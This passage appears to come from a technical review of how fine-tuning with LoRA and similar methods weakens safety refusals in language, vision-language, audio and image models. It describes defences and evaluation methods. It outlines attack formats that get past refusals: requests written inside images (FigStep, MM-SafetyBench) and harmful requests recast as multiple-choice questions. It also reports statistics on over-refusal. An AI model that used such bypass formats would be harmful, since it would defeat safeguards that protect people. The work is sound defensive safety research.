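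Random directions would give a similar value. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 224 attention and MLP matrices, which gives 14,336 cosines. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine between random directions is 1/64, and the largest of 14,336 would be about four times that, or 0.06. So the safety adapter overlaps with the model's main directions about as little as a random adapter would.

LoRA's starting values may explain much of this. The input directions of an update BA depend on A, and at a learning rate of 0.00001, A may have stayed close to its random starting point. But the starting values can't explain everything, because adapters trained on finance and code had higher overlap and reduced general ability more.

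The paper's mathematical argument is also too strong. It concludes that the safety update and the original weights can't interfere if their input directions are perpendicular. But large trained matrices normally have full rank, so their input directions fill the whole space and no update can be perpendicular to all of them. An update that avoids the eight leading directions can still interfere with the other 4,088.

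Low overlap isn't always a good sign either, because a large enough update perpendicular to the main directions could create an intruder dimension, which Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting. Mou and colleagues' capability scores are therefore stronger evidence for safety adapters than the geometry is.

Mou and colleagues found that rank had only a slight effect. Very high ranks made the safety gain smaller, and very low ranks reduced general ability somewhat more. They kept the scaling factor α at 16, so the multiplier α/r fell as the rank rose, which could explain the smaller safety gain at high ranks. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, rank 16 worked best.

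They also compared 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 leading directions for adapters of those same five ranks. Overlap stayed near zero until the number of directions exceeded the adapter's rank, then rose sharply. Directions beyond the rank contribute nothing to the update's output, so the rise isn't evidence about how safety works.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Both results can be true because the studies compare different things. Mou and colleagues compare a new safety update with the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare V with later updates and ask whether a filter based on V can remove the harmful part.

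Suppose a model's main ability uses the direction (1, 0, 0) and a safety adapter uses (0, 1, 0), so the adapter doesn't interfere with that ability. If maths training later moves the weights along (0, 1, 1), the part along (0, 1, 0) may both weaken refusals and help with maths. Removing that part protects refusals but loses some of the maths learning, even though the safety adapter was separate from the model's original ability.

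The studies also used different kinds of training. Ponkshe and colleagues tested updates from full fine-tuning, and the result could differ for low-rank adapters. Mou and colleagues trained adapters for safety, finance and code, but compared each only with the original weights. Comparing the safety adapter with the other two would have shown whether a filter could separate them.

### Replies from 2026

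*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) adds to the case against a single safety subspace. It examines whether different datasets identify the same safety-related weights, a slightly different question from the one Ponkshe and colleagues studied, and reports that they don't converge. It also gives a reason to expect some overlap between safety and usefulness, since a model has to understand a request before it can recognize it as harmful.

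Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, tested whether one subspace could repair every adapter. For each of eight professional domains, they trained one adapter on domain data alone and another on the same data plus safety examples. The difference between the two is the correction that would make the first adapter safe. If one subspace could repair them all, these corrections should be similar. In Qwen2.5-7B, their average cosine similarity across domains was 0.028, compared with 0.207 between the two adapters for the same domain.

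With a similarity of 0.028, the corrections could still have a small part in common. If each correction is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part, the shared part has about √0.028, or 17%, of the correction's length, which could be enough to affect refusals. Some of the unrelated part may come from variation between training runs, which the team could estimate by repeating the training on the same domain with different random seeds.

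The models in this test were base models without refusal behavior, so the corrections added refusals instead of restoring them. Arazzi and colleagues also found that their own repair method moved activations along a common refusal direction, much further on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Adapters may therefore produce a similar change in activations through quite different changes in weights.

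The best evidence that safety can be separated from useful learning comes from gradients. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients from refusal data with those from maths and code. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ten leading singular values accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's squared norm, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code. The safety gradient also mostly pointed against the task gradients, which would explain why harmless training weakens refusals.

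The concentration may come partly from the length of the examples. The rank of a gradient matrix can't exceed the number of tokens that produced it, and refusals are usually shorter than maths solutions. A fair comparison would use the same number of tokens for both.

Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) computes a safety gradient on one refusal example at every training step. If the task gradient conflicts with it, SPF removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the safety gradient's leading output directions (about ten are enough). Otherwise, it leaves the task gradient unchanged.

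| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on | ASR, ordinary fine-tuning | ASR, SPF | Task score, ordinary | Task score, SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 1.9% | None | None |
| Maths | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Database code | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% |

The original model had an ASR of 1.5%. SPF can also add refusals, because it blocks steps that weaken them and allows steps that strengthen them. Mistral's ASR fell from 23.6% before maths training with SPF to 1.8% afterward. A developer would need to check that model for over-refusal.

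This doesn't contradict the findings about V. SPF updates its subspace at every step using refusal data, while V is a fixed difference that contains everything the developer taught during alignment. Safety could be easy to locate at one moment in training without occupying a fixed part of the weights.

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that the problem is how researchers look for the safety subspace. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. According to the paper, these features can recover a safety subspace with arbitrarily small error, while searching the original activations directly leaves an error that can't be removed. This result is theoretical, and useful tasks may still rely on the safety-related directions it finds.

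*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety and general learning are entangled in the usual weights. It proposes rewriting the weights in a form that separates safety-critical components from those that adapt to the task.

### Why projection can still work

The simplest explanation is that the update is smaller, and Ponkshe and colleagues' tests with random subspaces support this. Keeping a random quarter of the directions reduced the harm from fine-tuning in all five models, even though those directions had no connection to safety. The deletion results from Ao and colleagues also support this explanation. But none of the studies covered here compared Safe LoRA with simply scaling the adapter down.

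Arazzi and colleagues found that a correction's direction predicted its effect on the attack success rate better than its size did. This doesn't rule out the smaller-update explanation, because shrinking an adapter restores refusals on an aligned model but not on a base model, which never refused to begin with.

Safe LoRA may also work because it corrects only a few updates. Those few could cause most of the harm, even if V can't separate the good and bad parts within each one. Ponkshe and colleagues projected every matrix or a single layer, so they didn't test this kind of selection. None of the studies covered here compared Safe LoRA's choice of updates with a random choice.

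The similarity threshold is not a reliable way to make that choice. In tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Safe LoRA lowered Gemma-3-4B's ASR from 48.85% to 4.04% and slightly improved its task score. With the same threshold, Llama-3.2-3B still had an ASR of 62.12%.

SaLoRA and GuardSpace build their subspaces from harmful prompts instead of V, so they may succeed for a different reason. Ponkshe and colleagues include SaLoRA among the methods their results call into question, but they never projected an update using its directions. GuardSpace's tests don't show whether a random projector that restricts the adapter equally would protect refusals just as well.

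Other groups have had mixed results with SaLoRA. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that it lowered the Llama model's attack success rate (ASR) from 60.58% to 40.58%, but the ASR on Gemma was 54.62%, worse than with ordinary LoRA. Arazzi and colleagues found almost no effect, with 54.48% compared with 54.14% for untreated adapters. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also tested AlignGuard-LoRA, which penalizes changes to sensitive weights, and found that it did not help, with ASRs of 71.54% on Llama and 49.23% on Gemma.

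A developer can check which explanation applies to their own adapter by adding a third version to the earlier comparison between a corrected adapter and one scaled down to the same norms. This version would project the same updates onto a random subspace, again with matched norms. If all three refuse equally often at the same task accuracy, the safety subspace isn't contributing anything, and scaling down the adapter is easier.

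## Adapters in vision-language and image-generation models

A vision-language model can refuse a typed request and still answer it when part of the request appears in an image. Training a text model to process images can also remove many of its text refusals, even when the training data is harmless. LoRA doesn't reliably prevent either problem. The closest comparison of LoRA with full training was made on image generators, where the result depends on the LoRA rank.

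### How a language model takes in images

Most open vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors. A common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One version divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 squares and produces a vector for each. The connector, often a small MLP, converts these vectors to the length the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the user's text as input and generates the answer.

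Training usually has two stages. In the first, the developer trains only the connector, on images with captions. In the second, called visual instruction tuning, the developer trains the connector and the language model on questions about images, usually with the encoder frozen. There are three options for the language model at this stage:

- **Freeze it.** Text-only prompts then pass through the same weights as before, so text refusals can't change.
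- **Add a LoRA adapter.** Text refusals can change, but the developer can recover them by detaching the adapter for text-only requests.
- **Train it in full.** Text refusals can change, and there is no adapter to detach.

### The loss of text refusals

Early vision-language models kept the language model frozen but did not perform well on images, so many developers began training the language model in full. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, measured how this affects refusals. They took a standard set of conversations about images, removed every example that Llama Guard 3 or an image classifier marked as unsafe, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the rest for one epoch.

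The average attack success rate (ASR) on two text-only tests, as judged by Llama Guard 3, rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. This average mostly reflects WildJailbreak, whose prompts try to get around refusals. On the other test, SorryBench, ASR rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. The model's average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and languages stayed at 51.4%.

Llama-2-7B-Chat also refused 68.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts before training and 19.6% afterward, so some of the rise in ASR could reflect a loss of excess caution. But when Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna, another chat model, its ASR rose from 11.6% to 58.7% while its over-refusal barely changed, from 27.3% to 25.3%. A loss of excess caution therefore can't explain most of Vicuna's rise in ASR.

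These experiments trained the language model in full and included no adapters, so they don't show how much LoRA would have preserved.

### Why text refusals don't cover images

After the same training, the Llama-2 model gave harmful responses to 96.2% of the test prompts that included images. The language model couldn't read images before fine-tuning and had never learned to refuse them, so there were no image refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

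One of the tests, FigStep, puts the harmful request in the picture as the heading of a numbered list with blank entries, and the typed prompt is an instruction to fill them in. MM-SafetyBench adds a harmful keyword to a related picture, and the typed prompt refers to what the picture shows. In both tests, the typed text looks harmless by itself.

The original safety training taught the language model to refuse harmful requests when it receives them as vectors made from typed words. The connector's vectors for a picture of the word "bomb" may be quite different from the vector for the typed word, because they only have to help the model produce the captions and answers in the connector's training data, which contains almost no refusals. A model can therefore read a request in a picture well enough to answer it, without refusing.

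Lee and colleagues' experiments with another model, Tulu-2, support this explanation. After tuning Tulu-2 on visual instructions, they gave it preference training on text-only safety data. Its ASR fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text, but only from 95.4% to 90.8% on images. Preference data that included images lowered ASR to 19.5% on text and 14.0% on images.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, found a similar gap in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a widely used vision-language model. The model refused 75.5% of XSTest's unsafe text prompts, but the image-based attacks in MM-SafetyBench and FigStep succeeded 96.4% and 100% of the time, respectively. The text and image tests use different requests, so the images may not account for the whole gap.

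Newer models refuse more harmful image requests, but not in every format. According to *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of harmful requests phrased as questions about an image, but only 9.7% of harmful requests to locate something in the image. Safety fine-tuning raised these rates to 92.9% and 96.5%. Developers whose products return coordinates or labels should therefore test refusals in that format as well as in conversation.

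### Adding refusals to harmful images

Lee and colleagues tried to restore safety with VLGuard, a set of about 2,000 image examples that pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless questions with answers. They either mixed it into visual instruction tuning or trained on it afterward. Accuracy is the average on three multiple-choice tests about images.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR, text | ASR, images | Over-refusal | Accuracy |
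|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual instruction tuning only | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| VLGuard mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| VLGuard afterward | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |

Mixing in the safety data taught the model to refuse most harmful images but restored few text refusals. Training on it afterward did both, at a high price in over-refusal and accuracy. (The paper's text gives the accuracy as 42.6%.)

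The fall in accuracy is probably less serious than it looks. Nearly all of it comes from MME, a test with two possible answers per question, where the score dropped from 61.2% to 2.01%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must usually have refused or answered in the wrong format. On the other two tests, accuracy fell by 5.2 and 2.8 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues used LoRA to safety-train LLaVA-v1.5-7B on VLGuard alone, and its over-refusal on XSTest rose from 8.0% to 48.0%. Lee and colleagues used full fine-tuning on VLGuard for a Vicuna model built with the same recipe as LLaVA, and its over-refusal rose from 25.3% to 92.8%. LoRA may have caused less over-refusal, but the comparison is rough because the two teams measured very different rates even before safety training and didn't match their training settings.

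Wang and colleagues also reduced over-refusal from 48.0% to 22.8% by mixing 5,000 ordinary image conversations into the LoRA training. The ASR remained low, at 0.18% on MM-SafetyBench and 0% on FigStep. Accuracy on science questions with images fell from 70.1% to 68.4%, compared with a fall to 65.2% after training on VLGuard alone.

They also replaced the harmful training images with random harmless ones, which made almost no difference for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. They concluded that the model could still refuse, but that visual instruction tuning had strongly biased it toward complying. Safety training may instead have taught it to refuse prompts that resemble these attacks, without teaching it much about harmful images. The Llama-3 version of LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the series, did less well with the random images, with an ASR of 38.4% on FigStep.

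Over-refusal remains a problem in newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites a 2026 result in which training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard raised its refusals of harmless requests from 21.0% to 95.0%. But safety training doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) trained InternVL2.5-8B on examples with several images and written reasoning about safety. The ASR fell sharply on several safety tests, and average accuracy on five general tests rose by 0.83%.

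### Merging the safe and useful models

Lee and colleagues found a better compromise by averaging weights. They took the model trained on VLGuard afterward and a second model, which they had given more training on image conversations. The merged model used 40% of the first model's weights and 60% of the second's. Both had started from the same vision-language model with weights θ, so the result is

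θ + 0.4Δ_safety + 0.6Δ_chat

where each Δ is the change made by the extra training. Two-fifths of the safety update was enough to bring the ASR down to 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images, with an accuracy of 61.6%.

They chose the 40% weight using the same tests, so the result may be slightly optimistic. Merging also worked less well for Vicuna. The merged model was about as safe, with 31.1% over-refusal, but its accuracy was only 49.4%, compared with 61.9% for the version trained on more conversations.

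A developer with a safety adapter can try something similar by multiplying the adapter's α by 0.4 and checking whether most refusals remain. SafeMERGE, described earlier, applies this correction more selectively by blending only some matrices.

### Freezing some of the language model

Lee and colleagues also looked for the layers where refusals were lost. They gave harmful prompts to the language model before and after visual instruction tuning and compared its activations at each layer. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the early layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 (counting from 0), and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. Earlier research had identified layers 6 to 14 as "safety layers" that help a model recognize and refuse harmful requests.

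Low similarity doesn't show that a layer's own weights caused the loss, because each layer receives the changes made by all the layers before it. Freezing parts of the model during training is a better test:

| Frozen layers | ASR, text | ASR, images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

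The first row should match the main result, but its text ASR is 58.6% instead of 54.4%, so differences of a few points may be noise. Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the text ASR by 17 points without reducing accuracy. Freezing the last 17 layers left even fewer weights to train but preserved no refusals, so training fewer weights doesn't by itself explain the benefit.

This result also weakens the case for leaving a task adapter out of the late layers. Keeping the late MLPs intact didn't help here, even though they contribute strongly to refusal, probably because their inputs had changed. Leaving the adapter out of the middle layers is worth testing instead. Those layers gave the best result for adding refusals in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's tests, so they may be a good place for a safety adapter and a poor one for a task adapter. But freezing the middle layers still left a text ASR of 41.3%,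 four times the original model's, and hardly changed the results on images.

### Freezing only the encoder

Freezing the encoder doesn't protect refusals if the language model still has an adapter. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three models that accept speech. They froze the audio encoders and trained LoRA adapters on the language models' attention and MLP matrices, at rank 8 or 16 with α set to twice the rank. The training data were harmless spoken questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed.

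Training Kimi-Audio on a random quarter of the questions in one dataset raised its harmfulness rate on spoken AdvBench prompts from 4.62% to 5.38%. Training it instead on the quarter whose transcripts were closest in meaning to harmful prompts raised the rate to 87.12%. Both runs used the same rank, placement and learning rate, so none of these settings guarantees safety, even when the training data is harmless.

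The results were also erratic, so developers shouldn't draw strong conclusions from any single run. Choosing the closest half of the questions gave a harmfulness rate of 27.50%, and adding café noise to the recordings in the worst run lowered that run's rate to 0.96%.

The input format also affected harmfulness. Audio Flamingo 3 had a harmfulness rate of 20.19% after training on one selected set of recordings, but 2.12% after training on their transcripts. The team measured a refusal signal in the language model by comparing its activations for requests it refused and requests it answered. In one late layer, this signal fell from about 186 to 34 after audio training but stayed near its original level after text training. For Qwen2.5-Omni, text training did more harm than audio training, so developers can't assume that one format is safer.

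Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still recognize harm but stop refusing. The evidence that they stop refusing is stronger. A frozen encoder still sends the same information to the language model, but that doesn't prove the language model still recognizes it as harmful. The refusal signal for Qwen2.5-Omni is also unreliable, because the comparison behind it included only one harmful prompt that the model had answered before fine-tuning.

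Adding a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests lowered the harmfulness rate on AdvBench to between 0% and 0.58%, even for badly damaged models. A developer can try this without retraining, but should check that the prompt doesn't cause over-refusal.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Roh and colleagues compared a frozen language model, LoRA and full training on the same task. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier research that safety falls further when training changes a larger share of the weights. That would favor LoRA, but the layer-freezing results show that it also matters which layers are changed.

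Repeated training is another risk. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Janus-Pro-7B, which reads and generates images. One training run caused no measurable loss in untrained abilities. After three consecutive runs, the model had lost the skill from the previous run, and its perplexity on general text was 10 to 100 times the original model's. They measured abilities rather than refusals, but the result is a good reason to repeat every safety test after each new adapter.

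### Projection in multimodal models

The tests of Safe LoRA, SaLoRA and GuardSpace described earlier all used text models. A developer could apply these methods to the language model inside a vision-language model, but would face two extra problems.

Safe LoRA's alignment difference V exists for the language model but usually not for the connector, which has no separate aligned and unaligned versions. V also mostly reflects training on text, so it may contain little about refusing harmful images.

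GuardSpace preserves the starting model's behavior on harmful prompts, so a model that already answers 96% of harmful image requests would keep answering them. The developer would first have to make the model refuse such requests, then use GuardSpace to preserve that behavior.

*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) uses projection to change activations as the model runs, rather than to change the adapter's weights. It adjusts a layer linked to safety using information from a later layer, where the model has combined the image and text. On a version of MiniGPT-v2 fine-tuned with LoRA, it lowered the attack success rate from 93.40% to 0% on FigStep and from 49.82% to 0.15% on MM-SafetyBench. Accuracy on two image-question tests didn't change, and a third score fell from 14.68 to 14.13. These results show that intervening on activations can help, but they don't show whether projecting the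 adapter's weights would work.

### Image generators suppress content instead of refusing

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. At each step, cross-attention layers feed information from the user's prompt into the developing picture. These models normally produce a picture for every prompt, so safety training tries to keep nudity, violence and other unwanted content out of it. A model counts as safe if that content is absent, even if it doesn't refuse the prompt.

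*SPQR* tests whether this suppression survives harmless fine-tuning. The team applied 11 suppression methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned each resulting model on about 5,000 captioned everyday photographs, using LoRA, training only the cross-attention layers, or training the whole image-generating network. They then used two classifiers to detect harmful content in images generated from harmful prompts. On 250 human-labeled images, the classifiers missed 11% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones.

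The robustness scores below are for the four suppression methods that the team also tested at different LoRA ranks. Higher is better.

| Suppression method | Full training | Cross-attention only | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.194 | 0.087 | 0.061 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.867 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.619 | 0.742 | 0.571 | 0.398 |
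| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.923 | 0.819 | 0.671 |

LoRA preserved suppression better than full training for three of the four methods at rank 4, but worse for three of the four at rank 16. Raising the rank lowered the score every time, including on two newer versions of Stable Diffusion. Across all 11 methods at rank 8, LoRA did better than full training for six, worse for four and the same for one.

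Even this mixed result may make LoRA look better than it is, because the LoRA runs lasted one to three epochs and the full fine-tuning runs lasted 10 to 20. Every run used a learning rate of 0.0001. In a separate test, higher learning rates lowered the robustness scores.

Training only the cross-attention layers did worse than full training for 7 of the 11 methods, even though it changed fewer weights and ran for fewer epochs. These layers connect words to pictures, so changing them may easily restore a link that the suppression method had weakened.

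The scores are useful for ranking the methods but not for measuring the damage. The paper defines robustness as

1 / (1 + exp(Δh))

where Δh is the change in harmfulness after fine-tuning. A model that didn't change should therefore score 0.5. One method, SalUn, scored 1.000 after LoRA training, but its harmfulness was only 0.2% before fine-tuning. Even a fall to zero would give a score of about 0.55, so the reported scores must come from a different calculation.

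Ordinary quality checks wouldn't reveal the damage, because after fine-tuning, image quality improved for all 11 methods and the pictures matched their prompts at least as well as before. Strong suppression can also make a model useless, much as over-refusal does. Before fine-tuning, EraseDiff scored 0.988 out of 1 for safety but only 0.050 for image quality.

Applying the suppression method again after fine-tuning may repair some of the loss. In a small test after full training, this recovered 86% of the original safety level for RECE, one of the most robust methods, and 60% for FMN, one of the least robust.

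## Testing the result: refusal kept and capability lost

An attack success rate (ASR) alone can't show whether a model has kept its refusals and learned its new task. The rate may be low because the model refuses too much or has lost most of what the adapter learned, and it may be high because nonsensical answers count as successful attacks. When other groups tested Safe LoRA, which corrects a finished adapter by projection, the results ranged from a large gain in safety with almost no loss of capability to a loss of both safety and accuracy.

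### The order of the tests

A developer can check a fine-tuned model in seven steps:

1. Run every test below on the original model, to have a baseline.
2. Set a target for task accuracy, and for each method pick a checkpoint that reaches it.
3. Give those checkpoints at least two sets of harmful prompts, and score the responses with two different kinds of judge.
4. Give them harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to measure over-refusal.
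5. Check that the responses to both kinds of prompt make sense.
6. Test general abilities that the training data didn't cover.
7. Repeat the training with other random seeds before trusting a small difference.

The prompts used to choose a threshold, a penalty or a checkpoint should not appear in the final test.

### Setting the task target

In their 2026 study, Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the original tests of Safe LoRA and SaLoRA used different layers, ranks, learning rates, prompts and judges, so readers can't compare the results. They argue that developers should first choose settings that make the model good at its task, as they would in practice, and then measure safety.

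Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-8B, all in their instruction-tuned versions, on five harmless datasets:

- Alpaca, the set of general instructions, which has no standard accuracy measure.
- GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems.
- Science10k, a set of harder science questions with written reasoning.
- ARC, grade-school science questions that the model answers with one letter.
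- BoolQ, questions about a passage that the model answers with "True" or "False".

The LoRA runs used ranks 16 and 64, with adapters on either the query and value matrices or all linear layers. Each run set α equal to the rank, used a learning rate of 0.0002, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. This gives 20 LoRA checkpoints for each model-dataset pair, or 400 in total.

Accuracy was usually highest after the last epoch, so most developers would choose that checkpoint. Harmfulness often rose in the first epoch or two and then fell, so a study that trained for only one epoch could overstate the harmfulness of the model a developer would release. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was the only one more harmful on average at the end of training than at the start. Qwen-3-4B began with a harmfulness rate of 27.01%, and fine-tuning generally made it safer.

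Harmfulness doesn't always fall again later in training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly for five epochs, and harmfulness either kept rising or stayed at its higher level. Their learning rate was a tenth of the one Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, and they used a judge of compliance instead of a content classifier. Vishnubhotla and colleagues often found that harmfulness in Llama-3.2-1B fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose, so the choice of judge may explain part of the disagreement.

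The test task must be one that fine-tuning improves. Otherwise, a correction that deleted the whole adapter would seem to lose no capability. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues first tried general instructions and dialogue summaries, but the original and fine-tuned models scored about the same. They switched to a task that tests how well models follow detailed instructions, where fine-tuning raised the scores by 8 to 9 points.

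Some of the improvement may only be better formatting. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured 45.94% accuracy on GSM8K for the original Llama-3.1-8B, while Djuhera and colleagues measured 73.80%. The original Llama-3.2-1B scored 19.28% on ARC, where guessing would give about 25% because most questions have four choices. Both models probably gave some correct answers in a form the scoring program didn't recognize. A developer should therefore try a clearer prompt, or add a few worked examples, before deciding how much fine-tuning has taught the model.

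### Choosing harmful prompts

Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined 1,840 harmful questions from four sources: SORRY-Bench, the unsafe half of XSTest and two selections from the BeaverTails collection. For one selection, BeaverTails-Intent, they used GPT-4o to pick 500 prompts with clearly harmful intent.

Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less harmful can depend on the test prompts. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness rate well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. SORRY-Bench covers 44 kinds of risk, including unqualified medical and legal advice, so a model could refuse more requests for advice but fewer plainly malicious requests. Averaging the two results would hide this difference, so developers should report them separately.

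Larger losses are easier to detect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), training on just 100 harmless examples removed most of the safety that earlier alignment training had added, and two benchmarks besides the main one also showed a loss. But the size of a loss can differ greatly between benchmarks. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) used LoRA to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three harmless tasks in a row. Averaged over all six orders of the tasks, the model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 5.8% to 33.5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 1.2% to 12.8% on AdvBench. Although the same judge scored both sets, a developer who used only AdvBench would have seen a much smaller increase.

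The number of prompts limits what a test can detect. If a model's true ASR is 5%, a test with 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and one with 1,840 has a margin of about 1. Comparing the original and fine-tuned models prompt by prompt helps. Suppose the original model answers 10 of 500 harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model answers 22, because it answers 15 that the original refused and refuses 3 that the original answered. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time, so fine-tuning probably did weaken refusal.

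A vision-language model also needs harmful prompts with images, since its text refusals may not carry over to them.

### Choosing judges

Judges disagree partly because they measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used two judges. The one released with SORRY-Bench checks whether a response helps with the request, and Llama Guard 3 checks whether the content is unsafe. For models trained on Alpaca, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, so some responses must have answered the question safely instead of refusing. The two measures agreed more closely for the larger models.

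*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven judges on the same responses. Their overall kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was only about 0.23. Two prompted language models agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.668, while the StrongREJECT scorer, which looks for compliance, and Llama Guard 3 had a kappa of 0.115. A developer therefore learns more from using one judge of each kind than from using two similar ones.

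Studies comparing the judges with human raters disagree about how reliable the judges are. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors were safe responses that it counted as compliant. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,442 human-verified responses to adversarial attacks, reports that judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip and substantially overestimated attack success. A judge's accuracy on one kind of response may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

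Even a low judge error rate can distort the results for a safe model. If a model answers 2% of harmful prompts and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the safe responses, the measured ASR will be about 7%. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so the judge may make more mistakes on either the original or the fine-tuned model. This would distort the comparison between them, whereas equal errors would mostly cancel out. A developer can check for this by labeling about 100 responses from each model by hand, without knowing which model wrote them.

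Measurements of the model's internals can't replace these tests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the refusal direction, the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts, in Mistral-7B. After ordinary fine-tuning, its cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.737, and the attack success rate on HarmBench was 69.6%. When they mixed refusals into the training data, the similarity was 0.718, and the attack success rate was 1.0%. The direction had moved about equally far in both cases, although only the second model still refused almost all harmful requests.

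### Coherence and general ability

A model trained to answer with one letter or word may answer everything that way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on ARC and BoolQ often answered harmful questions with a single letter or word. One model trained on BoolQ answered "FALSE" to a request for help destroying the evidence of a murder.

Llama Guard 3 marked many of these fragments as unsafe. The most accurate LoRA checkpoint for Qwen-3-4B on ARC had a harmfulness rate of 48.74%, compared with 27.01% for the original model, and the same setup with Qwen-3-8B gave 35.76%, up from 6.80%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute these rates to a loss of coherence that the classifier mislabeled as harmful. A single letter neither explains how to destroy evidence nor refuses to, so these results don't show whether the models would still refuse if they wrote full sentences.

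To detect the problem, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the perplexity of each response with GPT-2, an older language model. High perplexity means the text is unusual. Harmfulness rates for Qwen-3-4B rose with perplexity, so the classifier may be responding to strange text. Perplexity can miss fluent but irrelevant responses, so a developer should also count very short responses and read a sample.

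Another option is to give the judge a separate label for incoherent text. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) instructs its judge to use separate labels for harmful responses, responses that neither refuse nor give direct instructions, gibberish, and gibberish that contains harmful material. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for judges, counts a response as harmful only if it is relevant and useful as well as unsafe. A response that begins "Sure, here is" and then stops doesn't meet that standard, but a judge that only looks for refusal phrases would count it as a successful attack.

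If the finished product will return only a letter or a word, ordinary harmful prompts may test the wrong behavior. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting those prompts in the format of the task. They cite a 2026 result in which turning harmful requests into multiple-choice questions systematically bypassed refusals, so a model that outputs only letters can still make harmful choices.

The developer should test general ability on something unrelated to the training task, such as science questions for a model trained on summaries. If the score falls below chance, the developer should read the answers, because refusals and formatting errors can look like lost knowledge.

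### Over-refusal

Results vary as much between tests for over-refusal as between tests for harm. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used XSTest and 500 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests chosen because models often refuse them. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 4.8% of the XSTest prompts and 72.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. A developer who used only XSTest would think that this model rarely over-refused.

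They also compared two ways of keeping refusals during LoRA training. Both used the same 500 examples, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. One method trains the model to produce the example responses. The other, distillation, penalizes changes to the scores the original model gave each possible token in those responses. The table gives averages over three orders of the training tasks, with ASR measured on HarmBench.

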